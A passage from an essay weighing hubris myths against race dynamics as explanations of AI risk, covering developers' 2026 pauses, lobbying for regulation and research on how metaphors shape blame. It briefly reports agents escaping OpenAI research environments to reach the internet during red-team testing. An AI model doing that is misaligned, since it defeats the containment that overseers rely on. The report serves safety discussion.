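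But Daedalus was partly responsible for his own situation. Minos's blockade forced him to fly, but in the usual version he was on Crete because he had fled there after attacking his nephew out of jealousy. An AI company that helped start a race and now says the race leaves it no choice is in a similar position.

### Hubris without a proud person

In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, applies the word "hubris" to methods rather than to a proud character. Her "technologies of hubris" include risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which governments rely on to predict and control dangers even when much is uncertain.

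She finds three weaknesses in them. They concentrate on what experts can measure and neglect what falls outside that. They make political choices look technical, which gives the public less chance to dispute them. They cope badly with objections that fall outside their own assumptions. For example, toxicologists have become very good at testing chemicals one at a time, but in ordinary life people are exposed to many at once.

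A modest official who used these methods would make the same mistakes as an arrogant one. The same could happen at an AI company that tests its models for a list of known dangers and releases any model that passes. If a danger is missing from the list, the results will look reassuring however humble the testers are. Hubris in Jasanoff's sense would therefore persist even if humble people replaced arrogant ones, which is what critics say about structural causes.

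Her remedy is institutional too. She wants officials to ask how they have framed a problem, who is most vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how they will learn from experience. A law could require an AI developer to answer such questions publicly before releasing a model, and a regulator could check whether the company had consulted the people it put at risk.

Jasanoff does stretch the word "hubris" a long way by applying it to methods, which cannot be proud. If the word covers every institution that trusts its own predictions too much, a critic of the myths who blames institutions and a defender who blames hubris may want the same reforms, though they would still disagree about which word to use in public.

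### What audiences hear

The critic can accept all of these readings and still object to the myths. People who hear AI called a new Tower of Babel do not usually know about the fallen brick, and speakers who mention Icarus rarely discuss Minos. If most people hear a story about a proud man who deserved to fall, that is the story that will influence them. Defenders of the myths concede some of this. Polonetsky and Tene write that Babel has become a "commonplace warning against hubris" and offer the rabbis' readings as a correction.

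The history of the Babel story also supports the critic. In Genesis, a crowd builds the tower, but Josephus, writing within the Jewish tradition, turned the crowd into followers of one wicked king. Leo contrasted two ways of working together, yet ITIF still thought it necessary to deny that AI represents hubris. ITIF's own summary of Leo's warning does, however, also mention domination and uniformity.

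Defenders can answer that interpretations change. Many of Alexander's readers learned to think about competition from his Moloch, and a preacher can tell the story of the brick in a minute. A critic may ask why anyone should start with a story that needs correcting when they could use Moloch or simply describe the incentives. One answer is that far more people already know Babel.

This version of the objection depends on what listeners conclude, which biblical scholarship cannot establish. A researcher would have to tell some people that AI is a new Babel, tell others about the race between developers, and ask both groups who is to blame and what the government should do.

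## Whether AI developers are forced to race

Describing AI development as a race corrects a story about pride only if the race really leaves developers little choice. The third premise of the argument against hubris stories is that the danger would be about as large under humbler leaders. The current leaders have explained many of their decisions, and some of them slowed down in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what happens when leaders slow down.

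### Reasons for joining

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman was in effect applying the replacement test to himself, since he assumed that someone else would build AI if he did not.

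But a founder still deciding whether to enter a race has no investors to satisfy or customers to lose. Altman acted on a forecast about Google and a view about who ought to win. Other emails from the lawsuit show how personal such views could be. In 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and that they did not want to give Musk the chance to become a dictator either. *Racing to the Precipice* would treat this distrust as enmity, and founders who trusted Hassabis more would have felt less of it.

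Musk explained why he was building AI in June 2025, in remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. He said he had been "dragging my feet" because he did not want to make the Terminator real. Then he realised that it was happening whether he took part or not, and he preferred being a participant to being a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, but even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. If his taking part made no difference, as he said, then the race at most removed a reason to stay out, and he joined because he wanted to.

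Dario Amodei says nearly the opposite about Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that people used to talk about building AI as if it meant rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the risk depended heavily on the choices of its developers, and he founded a company to make better ones. If he is right, the third premise is false as stated, because it matters who is in the developers' position.

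Amodei also describes how one company can change the others. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It relies on competition for staff, so rivalry does not have to make every company less cautious. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to adopt responsible practices and a race to develop AI faster. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because even the best current safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

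Anthropic's record provides some of the best evidence for the structural view. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the replacement test in reverse, since much the same people made the promise and withdrew it as competition grew. That is what one would expect if their situation mattered more than their character. However, they might also have decided that the original promise was badly designed, or have come to care more about the company's success. The change shows that Anthropic expected to lose a lot by pausing alone, but not how much it would have lost.

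### What the pauses cost

Both companies did slow down later that year. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then kept its largest reinforcement learning runs on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a configuration error gave one of its models limited internet access. It suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, over safety concerns.

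These decisions show that a frontier developer can stop part of its work for weeks without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that its leaders were free to choose. After the break-in at Hugging Face, any chief executive would have had to worry about lawyers, customers and officials. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. Even a company that didn't value safety for its own sake would have wanted to repair those flaws.

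The shelved release is more informative because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, on 3 September, while admitting that it was finding its models harder to control and monitor. Cyprus Mail notes that those concerns did not delay the launch. OpenAI then held back the next version. Its leaders and main competitors were the same both times, so neither the race nor the leaders' character can fully explain the difference. The second model may have done worse in tests, or the public alarm that broke out between the two decisions may have changed what OpenAI could release without a backlash.

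OpenAI says that its caution has set it back. In August, it wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position. Neither statement gave a figure. By mid-September, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion, which suggests that investors did not mind the August pause. But investors can still want to back a company that has fallen slightly behind, especially if they expect the whole industry to grow.

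Anthropic has given more detail about its next delay, which was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted this, which makes it better evidence of choice than OpenAI's pauses. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. By Amodei's figures, then, competition from China was not much of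 an obstacle to a delay of this length, and competition from other American companies was a larger one.

But a delay can hurt a company's position without making the world much safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues during the delay and makes up most of the lost time. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that smaller-scale research will recover some of the delay but by no means all of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). If Lifland is right, Anthropic has shown that it can withstand a delay that slows it very little, but it is still unknown whether it could withstand one long enough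 to improve safety much.

Anthropic has also agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this rule as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. He therefore considers this rule the larger sacrifice, though it is less publicised.

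Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check these sacrifices. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knew the original November date and only it will decide when its security is good enough. Anthropic still released its new products in September and November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The post also mentions a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

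Holding Mythos back did not ruin Anthropic, which in November raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. This counts against the view that a developer must release each model at once or go under. But Anthropic was in the lead when it delayed the release, and a company in third place with less money might not have survived the same delay.

### Pressure that developers created

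Anthropic's IPO filing is a better guide to the pressure on it than most of what executives say, because companies going public have to list the risks to their business and can face legal consequences for false statements in a prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that earns its money this way has to keep producing new models, whoever runs it. But the lawyers who write these warnings include anything that might go wrong, so a warning does not show that the loss is likely.

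The filing also shows how developers can create their own constraints. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, which would cover less than a third of that. A humbler chief executive who took over tomorrow would inherit the contracts and need the revenue to pay for them. The replacement test would therefore show strong structural pressure today, but Anthropic's present leaders created that pressure by signing the contracts.

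Anthropic's founders can't easily claim that investors would fire them for being cautious because, as Mowshowitz notes, a special class of share will let them largely run the company for as long as they like. They could accept lower growth and keep their jobs, though they might lose staff, customers or their place at the frontier. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will pace its work only if the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. The delay Amodei announced a month later is a partial exception.

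### Asking for a rule

People who doubt that AI developers are forced to race have proposed a test. If a company wants everyone to slow down but dares not do so alone, it should lobby for rules that slow everyone, while continuing at full speed in the meantime. In 2025 the doubters could say they saw no such lobbying, but by the end of 2026 there was a good deal of it.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might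 become necessary. By common knowledge, he meant that many people would hold this view and each would know that the others did.

On 12 September Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and seeking cooperation with China while keeping export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that these companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, and that competition had helped produce the advances they now wanted to slow.

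Other leaders disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to set its own pace, and argued that legal liability already gave it a strong reason to prevent harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, rejected the idea of a pause. Huang's market position would explain his view regardless of his character, because slower development could mean fewer chip sales. Market position explains Zuckerberg's view less easily. Meta builds AI models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but Zuckerberg gave a different answer from their leaders, which suggests that the market did not dictate one. However, Meta also has a large advertising business to fall back on, and Anthropic and OpenAI have nothing comparable.

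President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China. His refusal matters more than Zuckerberg's or Huang's, because he could support a law that would bind every American company at once. As a structuralist can point out, any American president would feel some pressure from the rivalry with China, but a different president may well have decided otherwise. China was itself proposing security assessments and outside testing for AI at the time, so the rivalry did not prevent both governments from considering regulation.

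The companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House and repeated their appeal on 30 November. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and audits, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and let the government block training or release. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

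The appeals fit the structural view, but a company might make them for other reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. His objection is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which cost a small developer proportionately more, but weaker for the waiting period, which would mostly affect companies at the frontier. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and developers who comply with a federal law to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company that only wanted protection from start-ups would have little reason to ask for either.

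Amodei also did not say that he would stop if everybody else did. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. Only the first is about a rival, so he would still have the other two if every competitor agreed to stop. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The answer would distinguish a developer who claims that competition forces him to continue from one who wants to continue anyway.

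Amodei and Altman also describe slightly different problems. Amodei writes that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies, as one would expect from a developer in a prisoner's dilemma. Altman and Brockman complain that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Their problem is closer to a stag hunt, in which reassurance may be enough for companies to cooperate. They have started to publish a measure of how well their models predict text, which rivals could find useful, and hope it will become a shared measure of progress.

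How far developers are forced to race also depends on how much time they need. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. The United States could probably impose that delay on its own companies without losing its lead over China. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international deal. On his view, American companies could slow down by months before the rivalry between states became a real constraint.

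### Two people who left

An employee who thinks the work is too dangerous can leave. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start the British bomb project because he feared a German bomb, arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb. He left that December, and the Manhattan Project tested its first weapon seven months later. His departure changed nothing at the time, partly because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues.

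The Manhattan Project is a rare case of a race in which the main rival, Germany, dropped out. According to the structural view, the pressure should then have eased, but the work went on. Rotblat thought the most common reason was scientific curiosity, since his colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that protesting would damage their careers. A structuralist could answer that new rivals had replaced Germany. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. But the scientists had joined because of Germany, and nearly all of them stayed after it was no longer a rival.

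Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He explained why in public posts that spread far beyond the field, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic kept training models, but four days later Amodei published his essay, and the other chief executives responded the same day. Cyprus Mail treats Coxon's resignation as the turning point.

The timing does not prove that Coxon caused any of it. OpenAI's troubles with its agents, the employees' statement and the launch of Astra had all come before, and Amodei may already have been working on his essay, which runs to nearly 4,000 words. A more modest claim is that Coxon had an influence as a witness that he could not have had as a researcher. Anthropic could hire someone else to do his job, but an outsider who called the work too dangerous would not have carried the same weight. Rotblat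 later had the same kind of influence. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. If he had been able to tell his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving, some might have followed him, though many already knew that Germany was losing the war.

### Inevitability as an excuse

An executive who believes that the race is inevitable can use that belief to answer critics, and the belief may help bring the race about. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of racing. They argued that even if no race is under way, the language of winning and losing makes it harder to discuss AI's risks openly and can persuade governments and companies to start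 racing.

The stag hunt from the race models shows how this could work. With the payoffs used earlier, caution is a developer's better choice only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above two thirds. Suppose two developers each put that chance at 70%, so both are cautious. If a year of speeches about an unstoppable race lowers their estimates to 60%, both will race, although nothing else has changed. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that the speeches were right. Such talk would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

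Similarly, Altman and Musk each had some reason to predict that AI would be developed with or without them, and each made that more likely by founding another competing AI company.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, challenged the assumption that an AI race is inevitable. She pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies. For example, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about half a million people a year, for about three decades. She also argued that anyone who thinks AI will probably destroy the world has a self-interested reason not to build it, even without an international treaty. Persuading people that the danger is real may sometimes be enough to slow development.

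Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a test of whether someone who cites China as a reason to race is sincere. A developer who really thought that both losing to China and racing it could be disastrous would at least bring up a treaty. In 2025, they found little sign of this. Amodei has since called for coordination with China on safety, so it is now harder to accuse him of insincerity. But he does not propose the kind of treaty they have in mind, which would stop the race altogether.

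A structuralist can accept that inevitability is convenient to believe in and still argue that it is true. A shopkeeper who blames a price rise on his suppliers may be glad of the excuse, but the suppliers may really have raised their prices. The same goes for an executive who blames his competitors. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones, and encouraging talk would not remove them. Grace's vaccine is an imperfect comparison because a company that gave it up lost one product, and its competitors faced the same regulator. AI developers have no such regulator, and some of them think the winner could gain power over everyone else.

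Self-fulfilling beliefs are a kind of structure. A single developer who stops believing in the race will still lose if the others believe in it, just as one depositor cannot stop a bank run by leaving her money in the bank. On this account, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh have described how the trap works but have not shown that any one person can escape it. Leaders with a large audience have more influence than the depositor because they can change what others expect. The exchange on 12 September suggests that a few of them can do so in an afternoon, at least in words.

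### Telling constraint from choice

A longer pause by a single company would help show whether developers are forced to race. Suppose a developer announced a start date and then stopped for six months under outside inspection. If it lost many of its customers and staff, that would strongly support the structural view. If it lost few, executives would find it harder to say that they have no choice. The pauses of 2026 were too short, too partial and too difficult to check to settle the question.

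Another useful test is whether rivals copy a measure that puts a company at a disadvantage, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts they will if the commitment is credible. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have since given the evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, a concern that comes from having competitors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a better test, because a company that adopts it gives up time as well as privacy.

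Developers' responses to a binding law would be the clearest evidence of their motives. Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days before using a new model in its research, and China accepted a similar rule. Developers who had been racing only because of their rivals would have what they asked for, and should support stricter limits if the danger remained. Those who lobbied to shorten the wait, or looked for ways round it, would show that they had wanted to hurry all along and that competition alone had not forced them. This would not confirm the hubris explanation, because profit, curiosity or the hope of curing diseases could also explain their hurry.

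## How stories about proud creators affect public opinion

Congress is unlikely to pass a binding limit on AI development unless voters want one, and critics of hubris stories fear that such stories make voters want something else. The fifth premise of their argument is that people who accept a story with a culprit come to prefer remedies aimed at the culprit over remedies aimed at incentives or engineering. For this to be true, the story has to make people put more of the blame on particular individuals, and that blame has to make them less willing to support measures that bind everyone, such as licences, inspections or a treaty. But people could change their minds about blame without changing their minds about policy. A voter might want strict laws for the whole industry precisely because they blame one chief executive for everything.

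The premise also requires a comparison with people who hear no story, because the myth has done harm only if people who hear it support regulation less than they would have without one. If people who hear about Icarus support regulation less than people who hear about a race between developers, the Icarus story may have lowered support, or the race story may have raised it.

### Stone's causal stories

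The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that a hardship becomes a public problem only when people see it as something that humans caused and could change. Politicians and campaigners therefore compete to explain what caused it.

Stone sorted these explanations into four types, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises. An accidental cause is an event due to fate or luck, such as a flood. An intentional cause is a person or group who knowingly does harm. A mechanical cause is a machine, or a person acting like one, that carries out someone else's intentions. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate action with unintended consequences, such as a well-meant policy that backfires.

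Icarus chose to climb but did not want to fall, so his story is about an inadvertent cause. When a storyteller presents his fall as a punishment, the story starts to resemble one about an intentional cause, because the audience concludes that he deserved it. The textbook makes this shift easy by classifying companies that chose profit over controlling pollution as intentional causes, although they presumably did not want the pollution. By that standard, a developer who says that AI may kill everyone and builds it anyway is also an intentional cause.

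The harm in the story of the race is also inadvertent, since developers act on purpose but none of them wants a disaster. The main difference from the hubris story is that there is no single person to hold responsible. Stone thought that explanations based on complex systems do badly in politics because they identify nobody who could take responsibility and no obvious place to intervene. If she is right, critics who replace Icarus with an account of incentives may tell a more accurate story but motivate fewer people.

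### Television news and blame

Stone's theory is about how people argue in politics, and it takes experiments to find out what audiences conclude. In *Is Anyone Responsible?*, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic from thematic news. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to camera lenses. Episodic news is like a telephoto lens and covers individual cases and events, such as one family that has lost its home. Thematic news is like a wide-angle lens and would cover the housing market.

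Iyengar ran experiments on how thematic and episodic news affect whom people blame. According to Springer and Harwood (2023), people who saw thematic coverage of crime, poverty and unemployment blamed societal factors such as failed government programmes or the state of the economy. People who saw episodic coverage of poverty were more likely to blame the poor. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), Iyengar concluded that television's reliance on episodic news hides the connection between national problems and what political leaders do about them.

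Iyengar studied the link between blame and policy opinions in *How Citizens Think about National Issues*. People from Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. Their views about who was responsible predicted their opinions on all four issues, even after he controlled for party, ideology, knowledge and social class. But he did not assign people their views about responsibility, so some may have blamed whoever suited the policy they already preferred.

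The same article separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. The fifth premise conflates the two. Someone who thinks arrogant executives created the danger from AI can still think the government is responsible for dealing with it.

Iyengar's results may not carry over to hubris stories for another reason. A report on poverty shows someone who is suffering from the problem, whereas a hubris story about AI shows someone rich and powerful who is causing it. Audiences who blame a poor man for his poverty may decide that the government owes him nothing, but they have no such reason to want less government when they blame a billionaire for endangering them.

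A close focus on one person can also be an attempt to excuse him. Simmons (2019) tested how two texts affected reactions to a police shooting. The episodic text praised the officer's record, and the thematic text discussed racial differences between the police and the community. Simmons expected the episodic text to produce less blame. The evidence that the texts had any effect was inconclusive, but people's answers differed significantly by race and ideology.

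### A beast and a virus

Hubris stories are closer to metaphors than to news reports, and psychologists have tested a metaphor that makes a social problem look like a villain. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics.

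A separate group had already said that they would hunt down a real beast and cage or kill it, but that they would look for the source of a real virus and try to prevent its spread. The students treated crime similarly. Among those who read about a beast, 74% suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others suggested reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% said that the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

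People who pictured an attacker wanted to catch offenders and took less interest in the conditions that produce crime, which is the pattern that critics of hubris stories fear. In a further experiment, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" had almost as large an effect. Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading about crime had no effect. The metaphor affected which aspect of crime people chose to investigate when it came at the beginning of the paragraph, but not when it came at the end. A reference to Icarus may therefore have less influence at the end of a speech than at the beginning.

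Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that nobody had read a version without a metaphor, so it was impossible to tell whether the beast or the virus had changed people's minds. They added a version that called crime only "a problem" and ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, but found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. In the largest, with 1,026 people, 53% of those who read the beast version made an enforcement measure their first choice, compared with 55% for the virus and 56% for the plain version.

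In two of these experiments, Steen and colleagues also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. After reading either version, people favoured enforcement more. If AI is similar, any vivid account of the danger might increase support for controls, and whether the account mentions pride or competition might matter little. But the earlier question was about crime in the country's ten largest cities and the later one was about a single city with soaring crime, which could explain some of the change.

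Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Both teams had counted one of the measures, a neighbourhood watch programme, as enforcement, but a new survey showed that people now saw it as closer to social reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and combined data from both teams, 34% of those who read about a beast chose enforcement, compared with 30% of those who read about a virus. Under the old classification, the virus group chose enforcement more often. They then ran a new experiment without the ambiguous option, in which people chose between more street patrols and better schools.

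The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement in the main experiments, using each team's original classification.

| Experiment | People | Crime is a beast | Crime is a virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
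| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

A German replication was inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 students and graduates and reported the same effect as the first experiment. But they used a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it checks for a difference in only one direction, and left out the 26% of people who had suggested both kinds of measure equally. When they included these people, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

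Stories about proud creators probably have only a small effect on public opinion about AI, if any. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a metaphor could divide people more than their political party did. But in their 2015 experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between people who read crime described as a beast and those who read it described as a virus. A hubris story is longer than a one-word metaphor and might have a larger effect, but voters will also hear about AI from many other sources.

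### Moral conviction and compromise

Hubris stories might also affect policy by turning AI into a question of right and wrong. A moral conviction is a view that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong, not just preference. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people with strong moral convictions about an issue were less cooperative in groups that disagreed about it. Such groups also found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling the dispute. These results held after the researchers controlled for other measures of how strongly people felt.

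In three studies reported in *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017), people with moralised attitudes were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them, and forgo material gains. Ryan found this for economic issues as well as social ones, so the same could plausibly happen with AI.

Governing AI will take a lot of compromise. Regulators need help from companies that understand the models, and the United States and China would have to give something up to reach a treaty. A voter who thinks AI executives are wicked might reject a sensible deal because it leaves them rich and in charge. But the same voter might refuse to settle for a weak law. Moral conviction makes people less willing to compromise, and whether this helps depends on what they are holding out for.

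Neither study tested whether a hubris story gives people a new moral conviction. A story about competition could also do this, since a reader who pictures the AI race as child sacrifice to Alexander's Moloch is unlikely to treat AI policy as a matter of taste.

### What people think about AI

Some experiments have tested stories about AI itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes work by Hoes and Gilardi on the fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. After reading about existential risk, their participants worried more about catastrophe but no less about current harms. According to the review, such stories could still affect which problems institutions fund and regulate.

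Stories can also broaden what people think about. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read and discussed stories about medical AI with people who only read them and people who had no stories. The researchers sorted the harms each group named into 17 kinds. Without stories, damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy made up 79% of the answers. Entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more kinds, rose from 2.3 without stories to 2.9 with reading alone and 3.7 with reading and discussion. That is like going from 5 equally common kinds of harm to about 8 and then 13. None of these stories was a hubris myth, but the result counts against the idea that stories always narrow attention.

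Surveys suggest that people readily combine blame with support for general rules. YouGov asked Britons who was mainly responsible when AI goes rogue and breaks into a company's systems. In every age group, between 55% and 58% blamed the company that made the AI. Between 10% and 14% blamed individual researchers or engineers, except among people over 65, where 21% did. Only 8% of Britons blamed the government or regulators. Yet 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage, and a similar share wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing. Since at least 55% blamed the company and 64% wanted liability, at least 19% must have held both views.

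Anger is also compatible with support for rules. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In the same survey, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible. These figures do not show whether the angry people were the ones who wanted strict regulation, or whom they were angry with.

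Whom people blame also depends on the harm. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content*, only 12% of Americans thought the platform that carried harmful AI-generated political content was the most responsible for it. In a poll about unemployment reported by Gizmodo, 55% agreed that technology companies should be financially responsible for the jobs that AI eliminates.

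### How the race sounds to voters

Critics of hubris stories want the public to hear more about competition, but some people who hear about a race will want to win it. The day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the advertisement as an example of technology executives promoting a story that serves them.

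Public opinion on the AI race is mixed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that Americans broadly share the White House's view that their country is racing for dominance. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Similarly, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that safeguards were more popular than American leadership in technology in a poll commissioned by an artists' campaign.

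Many people evidently want both to lead and to be safe, and how a speaker describes the race may affect which they put first. Describing it as a trap gives people a reason to slow everyone down, while describing it as a contest gives them a reason to hurry. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, tested messages about an arms race with China. Its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concluded that anyone who warns about such a race has to explain the trade-offs between policies, not just use the word "race".

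People also bring their own images of AI to any story they hear. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng (2025) asked Americans for metaphors for AI and grouped the answers into 20 common types. These metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. This does not show that metaphors change people's minds, since people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

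### An experiment on hubris myths

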